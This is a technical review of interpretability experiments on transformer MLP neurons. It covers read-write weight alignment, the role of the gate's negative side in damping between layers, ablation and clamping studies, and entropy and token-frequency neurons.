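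In the largest model, 83% of neurons have a negative m, up from half at the start of training. Among the 16 neurons per layer with the largest absolute values of m, 98.5% do. Most neurons in these models are therefore weakening neurons. Seven neurons in ten write against the direction that activated them, and later layers read this output, but the scores for the next token hardly change. Only one neuron in 12 changes those scores appreciably, and five out of six of these are in the last quarter of the layers.

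This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that weakening neurons have an unusually large influence on the output. A typical weakening neuron in these models has a small direct influence, and its layer predicts that influence better than its class does. The rule might still hold for gated models, where weakening neurons are a minority and where, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan found, closed strengthening neurons do much of the weakening.

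Oh and colleagues reversed the sign of the output weights of neurons with a negative m, and the model's predictions shifted towards common tokens. This reversal changes a neuron's output from a w_out to −a w_out, which is twice the change that zero ablation makes, and in the same direction. To first order, zero ablation should therefore cause half the shift.

Reversal has an advantage over ablation as a test of the classes because it changes only the direction in which a neuron writes, turning a weakening neuron into a strengthening one. The neuron stays in the same layer and, until changes in the model's output feed back through the text, it activates on the same tokens and writes vectors of the same length. Depth, firing rate and write size therefore can't explain the difference between the original neuron and the reversed one, although they can still affect how much damage reversing one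 neuron does compared with reversing another.

But the reversal also flips the part of the write that is perpendicular to the neuron's reading direction. At a cosine of −0.8, that part is 0.6 times as long as the whole write. A cleaner test would reverse only the component along the reading direction. Damage of any kind might also shift predictions towards common tokens, since a model that has lost information about the context can still predict from word frequency. The shift would be stronger evidence if reversing an equal number of strengthening neurons, with equally large writes, changed the predictions in a different way.

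Oh and colleagues compared their strongest neurons with three groups: neurons with a positive m, neurons with output weights of similar length, and random neurons from outside the strongest 16. The second group only partly controls for write size, because its neurons aren't matched on how strongly they activate.

### Alignment and loss during training

In the models that Oh and colleagues trained, neurons' alignment and importance failed to develop together in two ways. This suggests that the angle between a neuron's reading and writing weights is not what makes it important.

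The pairing of reading and output weights differed from chance within the first hundred training steps, but the loss began to depend on the component of each output weight along the neuron's reading direction only between steps 1,000 and 2,000. So for hundreds of steps, the weights showed a clear pattern that contributed almost nothing to the predictions. Someone who inspected only the weights at step 500 would have found the classes in place and might have assumed that they affected the predictions.

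In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the output weights within each layer at one of four points in training, so that each neuron had another neuron's output weights, and then continued training on the same data. The output weights moved back towards those the neurons would have had without the shuffle, while the reading weights barely changed direction. When the researchers shuffled the reading weights instead, it was again the output weights that adapted. Training seems to adjust a neuron's output weights to fit its reading weights, and rarely the reverse.

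After the shuffle, 90% of the extra loss disappeared before the output weights had recovered halfway. At the three earlier points, the loss returned fully to that of the undisturbed model, even though the recovered output weights were substantially different from the ones the neurons would otherwise have had, with a cosine of only about 0.5 between them.

This means that how strongly a neuron's weights are aligned is a poor guide to how much the loss depends on that exact alignment. A finished model may still need its weakening neurons, because the continued training let every other weight adapt and an ablation does not.

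One result suggests that the weakening pattern serves a function. Strongly negative values of m developed in training on web text, children's stories, news and books, but not on web text with its tokens in random order or on tokens drawn independently with similar frequencies. The pattern therefore depends on the structure of real text. However, a model can learn only token frequencies from shuffled text, so almost any sign of useful learning would also be absent there. Oh and colleagues leave open which property of ordered text is responsible.

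### A clue from the last layer of OLMo-1B

In models without a gate, m and the dot product of the weights have the same sign in 96% to 99% of neurons. In gated models the signs can differ, because the gradient of the activation includes the output of the gate, which is negative when the gate is closed. If a neuron's gate is usually closed, m can be negative for a strengthening neuron and positive for a weakening one.

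In the first layers of OLMo-1B, the weights suggest that the strongest neurons amplify what they read, but m indicates that the layer counteracts it. This agrees with what Dam and Gopalakrishnan found for strengthening neurons with closed gates.

In the last layer, by contrast, the strongest neurons by m amplify what they read. The layer as a whole does too, unlike nearly all the others. Yet the 2025 survey found that the median read-write cosine is negative in the last few layers of all its models, including OLMo-1B. Both results would be expected if weakening neurons with closed gates were unusually influential in the last layer.

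The same result would appear if the layer's influential neurons were a few strengthening neurons with open gates, outnumbered by weakening neurons that have little effect. Sorting the last layer's strongest neurons by the sign of their read-write cosine and the state of their gate would distinguish between the two explanations, and requires only a run on ordinary text.

### Which way the prediction should move

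The term "strong effect" describes only the size of a change. If the classes describe what neurons do, the weights should also predict the direction of the change, and this prediction is fairly specific for late layers. Ablating a weakening neuron at tokens where its gate is closed should lower the scores of words that match the direction it reads, if those words were already somewhat likely, and barely change the scores of other words. When the gate is open, ablating the same neuron should raise the scores of the words it normally suppresses.

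In the 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze noted an apparent conflict in depletion neurons between what the model is about to predict and what the neuron promotes. When the gate is closed, the conflict disappears because the neuron promotes what the model is already about to predict. This might be why closed-gate activations of weakening neurons are influential, as they could decide the prediction when the right word is one of a few strong candidates.

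The best example so far is the "again" neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze credit in *GLUScope* with making the correct word more likely where "again" already ranks high. Ablation would test this directly. If "again" had a probability of 30% and removing the neuron's output lowered its logit by 0.5, leaving the other logits unchanged, its probability would fall to about 21%.

| | Intact model | Closed-gate write removed |
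|---|---|---|
| Probability of "again" | 30% | 20.6% |
| Loss if "again" comes next (nats) | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| Loss if a word with a 10% probability comes next (nats) | 2.30 | 2.18 |

The loss rises by 0.37 nats where "again" is the next word and falls by 0.13 nats where it isn't. If "again" follows 30% of the time, the average rise is 0.024 nats. The rise on "again" and the fall on other words confirm the interpretation, but the average alone would not show them. On closed-gate tokens where "again" is implausible, ablation should lower the loss slightly.

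This prediction applies to single neurons in or near the last layer. The relevant words differ between neurons, so testing a whole class would require scoring each neuron on its own words and then combining the results. If ablating weakening neurons raised the loss a lot on words unrelated to what they read, the read-write cosine would not explain the effect. The damage would have to come from the part of their write vectors that lies outside the read direction, or from later layers.

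Kong and colleagues show that the location of the damage can be informative. They removed only the negative values of a small set of neurons that separate similar inputs, and the extra loss fell on tokens that carry the grammatical structure of a sentence. Small losses in single layers added up over depth, and the same ablation did more harm later in training, as these neurons took shape. This supports the idea that negative values can matter to a model, but the researchers picked the neurons by how they separate inputs, not by the angle between their weights. If many of them are also weakening neurons, the two findings might be about the same neurons, and the apparent influence of the read-write cosine could come from how these neurons separate inputs. If few of them are, negative values would matter in both classes, and it would be harder to argue that a strong closed-gate effect is specific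 to weakening neurons.

### The stage hypothesis

The first half of the 2025 stage hypothesis concerns conditional enrichment neurons, so finding that weakening neurons have a strong effect at negative gate values does not test it. One could test it by ablating conditional enrichment neurons at the position of a subject such as "Egypt" and comparing the model's recall of facts about Egypt with its recall after ablating other neurons from the same layers.

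The result is awkward for the second half of the hypothesis, in which depletion neurons remove what the next prediction does not need. If weakening neurons are influential when their gates are closed, then part of their influence comes from adding to what is already in the residual stream, not cleaning it up. "Residual sharpening" could be broadened to include reinforcing the leading candidates, which sharpens a prediction just as removing their rivals does. But the hypothesis would then be compatible with both actions of the same neuron, and the sign of the read-write cosine would no longer indicate which action the last layers need.

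Ablating the two gate states separately could still test the clean-up hypothesis. If it is right, removing only the open-gate activations of late weakening neurons should raise the scores of unneeded words and spread the predictions out. If only removing the closed-gate activations has this effect, these neurons would be sharpening predictions mainly by strengthening what they read.

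## Removing only the negative side of the gate

Ablation removes everything a neuron writes. A narrower intervention changes only what the neuron writes when its gate value is negative, by multiplying the output of Swish or GELU by a factor λ. With λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and with λ = 0 the neuron writes nothing when its gate value is negative, as it would with ReLU.

Removing only the negative side of the gate eliminates the small subtractions a strengthening neuron makes when its gate is closed, while leaving the additions it makes when the gate is open. The experiment therefore tests whether those subtractions matter when summed over thousands of neurons.

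### Neighbouring layers partly cancel

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the cosine between the two was negative, at about −0.2 on average, most clearly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It would be zero or positive if layers only built on each other's output without cancelling any of it. Layers further apart did not cancel on average. The models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo-7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had appeared by 21%.

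The average over every pair of layers in that part of the network is somewhat smaller. Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the released code on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got a mean of −0.123, with −0.212 for the strongest pair.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled the previous layer's write, from removing it to doubling it. The next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the write. When the write was removed, the next layer often wrote along the direction of the removed write instead of against it. So the next layer responds to the previous layer's write, but part of what it writes along that direction does not depend on that write.

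### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan separated these parts. They ran each MLP twice, once on its actual input and once with the previous layer's write subtracted from that input. Measured along the previous write, and as a fraction of its length, what the next layer adds is then

attention + co-writing − damping

Attention is what the next layer's attention block writes along that direction. Co-writing is what the next layer's MLP writes along it when the previous write is missing from the MLP's input, and damping is how much less the MLP writes along it when the previous write is present.

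Suppose a layer in Llama-3.2-1B writes a vector of length 10. On average in that model, the next attention block subtracts 0.2 along the same direction. The next MLP would add about 2.8 if the write were not in its input, but the write lowers that by 5.0, to about −2.2. Together, the attention block and the MLP add −2.4, so the next layer undoes about a quarter of the write.

| Model | Attention | Co-writing | Damping | Net |
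|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.037 | 0.180 | 0.318 | −0.175 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.151 | −0.043 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | +0.076 |
| Pythia-160m (no gate) | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| GPT-2 (no gate) | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 |

Two layers cancel when the damping is larger than the other two terms together. This explains why GPT-2 was an exception in the 2025 study. Its MLPs damp the previous write, but its attention blocks and MLPs together add more along it than the damping removes. Phi-3-mini, another exception, does cancel weakly (a cosine of −0.052) once one subtracts the part of each layer's write that is the same at every token.

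Co-writing also explains the result with the write removed. Without the write there is nothing to damp, so only attention and co-writing remain, and their sum is positive in all the models in the table. A fixed response can look like compensation here, as it can in the self-repair of attention heads.

As OLMo-1B trained from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175, while damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304. The layers began to cancel when damping exceeded the rest.

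### How a share can exceed 100%

When Dam and Gopalakrishnan split this damping by kind of neuron and gate state, closed strengthening neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of it in the ten gated models.

| Contribution to damping | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening, gate closed | 0.203 | 0.531 | 0.227 |
| Strengthening, gate open | −0.069 | −0.045 | −0.012 |
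| Weakening, gate open | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| Weakening, gate closed | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| Total | 0.145 | 0.497 | 0.318 |
| Share from closed strengthening neurons | 140% | 107% | 71% |

A group's share of the total can exceed 100% because some contributions are negative. In TinyLlama, strengthening neurons with closed gates remove 0.203 of the previous write. Strengthening neurons with open gates and weakening neurons with closed gates add back 0.072, so the total removed is less than 0.203.

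These classes are defined by the sign of the gain-weighted product of input and output weights, not by the 0.5 threshold, so they include many barely aligned neurons. This matters less for damping than for an ablation, because each neuron's closed-gate term in the formula for average damping is proportional to this product, and neurons with a product near zero contribute almost nothing. But the paper does not report how much of the damping comes from neurons above the 0.5 threshold.

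Each neuron's effect can be small. Llama-3.2-1B has four MLP neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so the average neuron only has to remove about 12% of what lies along its own input weight for closed strengthening neurons to shrink the average direction by 47%, as they do in this model.

### Training the negative side away

The measured correlation between closed gates and cancellation could have another cause, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while slowly removing the negative side of the gate. They trained two copies of the model on the same 249 million tokens of web text, in the same order. In one copy, λ fell from 1 to 0 between 13 and 131 million tokens and stayed at 0 for the remaining 118 million. In the control, λ stayed at 1. They repeated this with three different orderings of the data, and the results agreed to within 0.008.

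| Tokens (millions) | λ | Damping | Cosine between adjacent writes | Cosine in control | Loss | Loss in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.336 | −0.184 | −0.184 | 2.685 | 2.685 |
| 52 | 0.67 | 0.268 | −0.143 | −0.163 | 2.784 | 2.773 |
| 105 | 0.22 | 0.160 | −0.082 | −0.162 | 2.868 | 2.763 |
| 157 | 0 | −0.005 | +0.022 | −0.165 | 2.964 | 2.747 |
| 249 | 0 | −0.002 | +0.021 | −0.170 | 2.888 | 2.723 |

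Removing the negative side of the gate eliminated the cancellation, while the control kept nearly all of it. Weakening neurons with open gates could have replaced the lost damping, but they hardly did. Averaged over random directions, they contributed 0.043 at the end, against 0.030 in the control, and total damping was 0.020, against 0.291 in the control. Co-writing also fell, from 0.208 to 0.082, so the change affected more than damping.

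At the end, the loss was 0.165 nats higher than in the control, which corresponds to 18% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. Setting λ to 0 removes everything that neurons write with closed gates, including the amplification by weakening neurons and any useful small writes, such as the "again" neuron's promotion of "again". The gap therefore doesn't measure the value of the damping alone.

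Llama-3.2-1B, which cancels more strongly, gave the same result in a single run. Its cosine went from −0.222 to +0.148, while the control's ended at −0.181, and its loss ended 0.341 nats above the control's. However, the control's loss also rose by 0.236 nats, so this training recipe harmed the model even with the gate unchanged. That harm is far too small to explain the difference in cosine, but it makes the size of the loss gap less trustworthy than in Qwen.

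### Training without the negative side from the start

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether models need the negative side to learn by training small Llama-style models from scratch with and without it. Removing it from a trained model cannot show this, because a model may rely on something it could have learned without. The smaller models each had 51 million parameters and were trained on 1 billion tokens, with two random seeds. The larger models each had 125 million parameters and were trained on 12 billion tokens, with one seed.

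| | 51M, normal gate | 51M, λ = 0 | 125M, normal gate | 125M, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damping | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| Median read-write cosine | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Share of strengthening neurons | 79% | 46% | 78% | 23% |
| Loss | 3.441 | 3.439 | 2.992 | 2.986 |

Removing the negative side reduced the damping to a third or a half of its value, and the remaining damping came from weakening neurons. The loss changed no more than it does between random seeds. However, this comparison could not detect differences below about 0.01 nats, and Shazeer's original comparison of gates with and without a negative side found a difference of about that size.

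The second and third rows are the most informative for the read-write cosine. Strengthening neurons became the majority only in the models whose closed gates could write. The two 125M models predict text equally well, but strengthening neurons make up more than three quarters of the neurons in the measured layers of one and less than a quarter in the other. So at this scale, the proportion of each class has little to do with how well the model predicts text.

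The researchers tried to separate two possible causes of the alignment: what closed gates write while the model runs, and the training signal that flows back through them. One version kept the writes and blocked the signal, and another did the reverse. The median cosine was near zero in both. But both versions trained worse, by at least 0.04 and 0.32 nats, so disrupted training alone might explain the missing alignment.

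None of these small models cancels between layers, with or without the negative side. They show where damping comes from, but they can't show whether a large model trained without the negative side would cancel in some other way.

### Switching it off in a finished model

One can also set λ to 0 in a finished model, without further training. In the ten gated models, this brought the average damping to within 0.052 of zero, but it also severely damaged them, raising their loss on ordinary text from between 2.0 and 2.7 nats to between 3.9 and 13.3.

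In a comparison run, the researchers randomly switched off neurons with open gates until they had removed the same total amount of gate output. This also broke the models, with losses of 4.4 to 10.0, but left 63% to 103% of the damping in place. Damping therefore depends on closed gates in particular. Because both runs broke the models, they provide little evidence about how working models behave.

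A gentler version sets only the smallest half of the gate outputs to zero. Between 59% and 85% of the outputs it removes come from closed gates. The models kept working, though their loss rose by 0.06 to 0.35 nats, and damping fell to 74% to 89% of its normal value. When the researchers removed randomly chosen open-gate outputs until the loss had risen by the same amount, damping stayed at 98% to 102%. This control is stronger than the previous one because it compares equally damaged models that still work.

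Removing the negative side of the gate breaks a trained model, but a small model trained without it performs as well as one trained with it. The damage therefore reflects how much the rest of the network came to depend on the negative side during training.

### Strengthening neurons that weaken

In the table of contributions above, summed over both gate states, strengthening neurons in TinyLlama remove 0.134 of the previous layer's write and weakening neurons remove 0.012. Strengthening neurons remove more than weakening neurons in all ten gated models, but there are also more of them, so this does not mean that each one removes more. Ablating the whole strengthening class in these layers would, on average, leave more of the previous layer's write in the stream, which is the opposite of what one would expect from removing amplification.

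In models without a gate, the cosine has the opposite sign but the effect is the same. Pythia-160m damps a random direction by 0.279, and active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights contribute 0.308, slightly more than the total. OLMo-1B switched from one arrangement to the other during training. When its layers began to cancel, open weakening neurons supplied 0.109 of an average damping of 0.112. By 3 trillion tokens, closed strengthening neurons had become the main source. Over that period the median cosine changed sign, but the layers damped their input more strongly.

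The public models ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B show the reverse, with similar cosines but different effects. Both are versions of Llama-2-7B whose makers replaced Swish with ReLU and then trained the models further.

| Model | Median read-write cosine | Average damping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.321 | 0.146 | 2.02 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | +0.299 | 0.017 | 2.10 |
| ProSparse-7B | +0.269 | 0.016 | 2.15 |

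The neurons in the converted models have almost the same weight geometry as before, but nearly nine tenths of the damping is gone. The converted models' extra training also differed from the original training in other ways, such as the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversion. The result agrees with the controlled runs on Qwen and Llama.

The cosine and the share of closed gates together are not enough to predict whether a model's MLPs damp the previous layer's write. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, 78% of neurons are strengthening and 74% of gates are closed, much as in the other gated models. Yet its MLPs do not damp that write (−0.013), and adjacent layers reinforce each other. Its unusual activation function and the constant it adds to each input value may partly explain this.

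### Does the next layer reject what it cancels?

Patrawala and colleagues interpret the cancellation differently. In their "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the first two. They state that they did not test the hypothesis.

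They did find that cancellation is more common where context matters. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 pairs of cancelling layers, and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Each additional thousand tokens of preceding text added about one pair.

Patrawala and colleagues' main evidence that the cancellation is selective comes from the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. After making the matrix symmetric, one can split the stream into directions that the layer treats independently. If a direction's eigenvalue is −1, the layer completely removes a change along it; at 0 the layer leaves the change alone, and at +0.5 it adds half as much again. The eigenvalues of the fifty directions that make up the largest part of the previous write clustered near −1 and near +0.5, as one would expect if the layer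 rejected some features and kept others.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the test on the same text, chose tokens and layers the same way, and added two comparisons, one with what the previous layer had written at a *different* token and one with a random direction.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous write at this token | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
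| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The next layer would remove about as much of another token's write as of the write it actually received. That other write was never proposed at this token, so removing it can't be the rejection of a proposal. For the MLPs alone, the write from another token was damped slightly more than the token's own in all ten gated models.

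The concentration in neighbouring layers doesn't require selectivity either. MLPs two layers after a write still damp it 90% to 95% as strongly as MLPs one layer after. But the layer in between has already removed part of the write, and attention tends to write more in the same direction, so the cosine is closer to zero.

One sign of selectivity in the table is that 29% of the eigenvalues are above +0.25 for the token's own write, compared with 16% for the other token's. The next layer therefore amplifies more of what belongs to the present token. In all ten models, strengthening neurons with open gates amplified the previous write more than a random direction, so open gates probably contribute to this difference. This is closer to the original idea of an enrichment neuron, which builds up a concept when it fits the text, than to the rejection of wrong candidates.

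Overall responses also cannot rule out rejection of single features. If a layer writes three candidates in equal amounts, removing 45% of each of the two wrong ones and none of the right one gives the same overall response as removing 30% of all three. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that distinguishing these cases would require a dictionary of the model's features. Their results undermine the inference from cancellation to rejection, because the contraction occurs whatever a layer writes, but some rejection could still occur in addition to the contraction.

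### Clamping the gates of a few neurons

Kong and colleagues removed the negative side from about 1% of neurons instead of all of them, without retraining the models. They chose "Wasserstein neurons", whose gate values are far from normally distributed. To find them, they ran the model on Wikipedia text, rescaled each neuron's gate values to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured the Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move to match the normal distribution. These neurons tend to give very different values for nearly identical inputs.

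A neuron that separates two tokens often gives both of them negative values. One such neuron in Pythia-1.4B, which has GELU and no gate, did this for eight of the ten pairs it separated most sharply. Most of the tokens in those pairs were function words such as "for" and "the". If the neuron gives one word −0.5 and the other −2, GELU turns these into −0.15 and −0.05, so later layers can still distinguish the words. Clamping negative values to zero makes the two outputs identical.

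The researchers compared this with clamping an equal number of random neurons, and with clamping the neurons whose distributions were closest to normal. In the second comparison, they clamped more neurons until perplexity had risen about as much as it did for the Wasserstein neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, this meant clamping about 40% of all neurons. They tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two sets of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and guessing would score 50%.

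| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Intact | 1% Wasserstein | 40% closest to normal | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| TSE (grammar) | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Average of eight other benchmarks | 73.8% | 69.9% | 63.3% | 73.9% |

Clamping the 1% of neurons classed as Wasserstein neurons brought accuracy on TSE, the grammar test, close to guessing. Clamping 40% of neurons did not harm grammar, but it did more harm to science questions and common-sense reasoning. Overall perplexity was about the same in both cases, so the Wasserstein neurons are not just more important in general. Mistral-7B gave a similar result. The contrast was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where TSE accuracy fell from 84.8% to 78.6% with the Wasserstein neurons clamped and to 82.4% in the matched comparison. The average of the other benchmarks fell by about 2 points in both.

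In another test, the researchers reversed the sign of the gate's output for negative values without changing its size. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than clamping did. They conclude that the sign itself carries information. Reversal also changes each output by twice as much as clamping does, so part of the extra damage may come from the larger change.

The early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping only the first four layers of Llama raised the error by 20% on one kind of TSE sentence, which tests words such as "ever" that normally need a negation earlier in the sentence. Clamping also did more damage in layers where more of the sharply separated pairs had two negative values, but Kong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because clamping erases the difference in exactly those pairs.

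In gated models, the selection of these neurons depends only on their gate values, not on the read-write cosine. The experiment shows that closed gates can carry specific information, but not whether strengthening or weakening neurons carry it.

Lost damping is also an unlikely cause of the grammatical errors. Clamping 40% of the neurons should remove much more damping than clamping 1%, unless the Wasserstein neurons contribute a very disproportionate share of it. Yet grammar survived the 40% clamping. Closed gates seem to do at least two things in these models. Thousands of them together shrink most of a layer's input, and a few keep similar words apart.

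## Ablating neurons chosen by other weight measures

Researchers compute several quantities from a neuron's weights besides the read-write cosine. At least one of these led to a specific prediction about ablation, which experiments largely confirmed. Researchers use that measure to identify entropy neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues found in the last layer of GPT-2 medium.

### Entropy neurons

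Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights are long but have little direct effect on the prediction. They measured a neuron's selectivity as the variance of the cosines between its output weight and the vectors that the output layer uses to score each token. If the variance is near zero, the neuron shifts all scores by roughly the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities.

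Such neurons are puzzling because weight decay should have shrunk a long output weight vector that did nothing. Katz and Belinkov, who noticed these neurons in 2023, guessed that they add a constant vector to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that they control entropy, but tested this only by artificially raising their activations. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested what the neurons do at their natural activations in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

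They predicted that the neurons act through the final normalisation. If so, ablating one should have little effect when the normalisation is held to the number it divided by before the ablation. For example, suppose the stream has a length of 100 without the neuron, and the neuron adds 75 at right angles to it, in a direction the output layer ignores, which makes the length 125. Suppose also that the scores of two candidate words differ by 2 without the neuron.

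| | Intact | Neuron removed | Neuron removed, normalisation held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length the stream is divided by | 125 | 100 | 125 |
| Difference between the two scores | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Probability of the likelier word | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Loss if that word comes next (nats) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Loss if the other word comes next (nats) | 1.78 | 2.13 | 1.78 |

Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the average absolute change in loss, which they call the total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation held fixed, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

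1 − direct effect / total effect

The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons. The direct and total effects of ablation were about the same for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was clearly smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. Mean ablation leaves a neuron's constant write in place, so the change in loss is also evidence that the entropy neurons do more than add a constant.

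The share of the loss change that came through the normalisation was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. This share can fall outside 0% to 100%, because the direct effect and the effect through the normalisation can oppose each other. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.03 nats directly and lowers it by 0.01 through the normalisation, the total is 0.02 and the share is −50%.

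Stolfo and colleagues also decomposed the output layer's matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly each affects the scores. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen directions have almost no effect, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into them. The more of a neuron's output weight lies in these directions, the larger the share of its effect that passes through the normalisation.

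Part of this result follows mathematically, because removing an output weight that lies wholly in directions the output layer ignores can't change any score if the normalisation is held fixed. The experiment also shows that such neurons vary enough on ordinary text to affect the loss, and that in LLaMA2 7B they change the entropy of the prediction but rarely change the most likely token.

The lower shares in Pythia and Gemma show that the prediction could have failed. In these models, the researchers counted the weakest 1% of directions as ignored, but those directions may still affect the scores. The researchers suspect that training plays a part. When Pythia-160M was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, its weakest directions were weaker than in the version trained without it.

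All of these neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for their loss. A test of strengthening neurons in layer 8 would not have this advantage.

### What the weights of entropy neurons leave open

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small hedges against wrong predictions. When its activation is above the mean, resetting it to the mean slightly lowers the loss where the model is right and raises the loss where the model is confidently wrong, as in the last two rows of the table.

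The effect depends heavily on the text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. Limiting neuron 2378 during the second copy to its average activation during the first lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron responds to attention heads that detect repetition. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on unrepeated text.

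Limiting two of the other five neurons, 584 and 2123, raised the entropy slightly instead. So the weights predicted how these neurons act, but not whether a given neuron makes the model more or less confident. One possible reason is that the neurons share a small set of directions, so a neuron can lengthen the residual stream vector by adding to what is already there or shorten it by canceling part of it.

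Token frequency neurons, another group in the same paper, show that the direction a neuron writes in can be misleading about its effect. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. Stolfo and colleagues found them by ablation, not from their weights. They ablated last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M, undid the part of the change in scores that followed word frequency, and looked for neurons whose effect shrank. One of these, neuron 417 in layer 23, suppresses common words, yet it brings the prediction closer to the word frequencies, because the model gives common words more probability than their frequency warrants.

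### Entropy neurons and copying from the context

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) further investigated the link to repetition in *Context Copying Modulation*. They gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer.

They selected entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They dropped the requirement that the output weight (w_out) be long, because the Llama-3-8B neurons that met the other criteria had shorter output weights than most. Length is also a poorer guide in a gated model like Llama, because the length of w_out can't be interpreted without the length of w_in.

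In Phi-1.5, the researchers took 12 neurons, fewer than 0.2% of those in the layer, and replaced each one's activation with its mean. The table gives the share of answers that changed, with the average for 100 random sets of 12 neurons in brackets.

| Answer before ablation | Changed to the copied answer | Changed to the remembered answer | Changed to another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | n/a | 0.3% (0.1%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |
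| Remembered | 0.4% (0.2%) | n/a | 0.1% (0.1%) |
| Other | 2.5% (0.3%) | 1.1% (0.2%) | n/a |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The clearest support is that ablating these neurons turned 2.5% of other answers into copied ones. They report figures of 6.2% for Llama-3-8B, 3.3% for GPT-2 and 2% for Pythia-1.4B. But the ablation rarely turned answers from memory into copied ones, even though the prompts were set up to test the conflict between memory and copying. It also turned other answers into answers from memory at more than five times the rate of random ablations.

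In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of the random sets did. In Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, the figures were only 92.5% and 91%, so the paper's conclusion that the neurons are consistently in the top 1% is too strong. The random sets also don't match the entropy neurons in write size, which could explain part of the difference.

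The mechanism that made the 2024 prediction convincing also cannot explain the 2025 study's result in Llama-3-8B. The models always answered with the highest-scoring token, and dividing all scores by the same number never changes which token that is. Llama's RMSNorm adds no constant after dividing, so a neuron that acted only through the final normalisation could not have changed any answer. The changes in that model must therefore come from the part of the neurons' writes that affects some tokens' scores more than others. LayerNorm does add a constant, so in the older models the normalisation could have changed a few answers where the top scores were close. The 2025 study is still evidence that a weight measure can find neurons that matter to copying.

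### Prediction and suppression neurons

Entropy neurons have little direct effect on token scores, whereas prediction neurons have output weights that closely match the few tokens they promote. Suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few tokens. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few extreme values dominate a distribution. To compute it, one subtracts the mean from the neuron's effects on all token scores, divides by the standard deviation, averages the fourth powers of the results and subtracts 3.

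A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If a neuron raises the scores of one token in a thousand by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, its kurtosis is about 995. A neuron that lowers those scores has the same kurtosis, so telling the two apart also requires the skewness, which is positive if the extreme values are positive.

In a gated neuron, however, the sign of w_out is arbitrary, so one has to record the sign of the neuron's activation on text to tell whether it promotes its words. Kurtosis also does not depend on the length of w_out, so it indicates which words an ablation should affect but not by how much.

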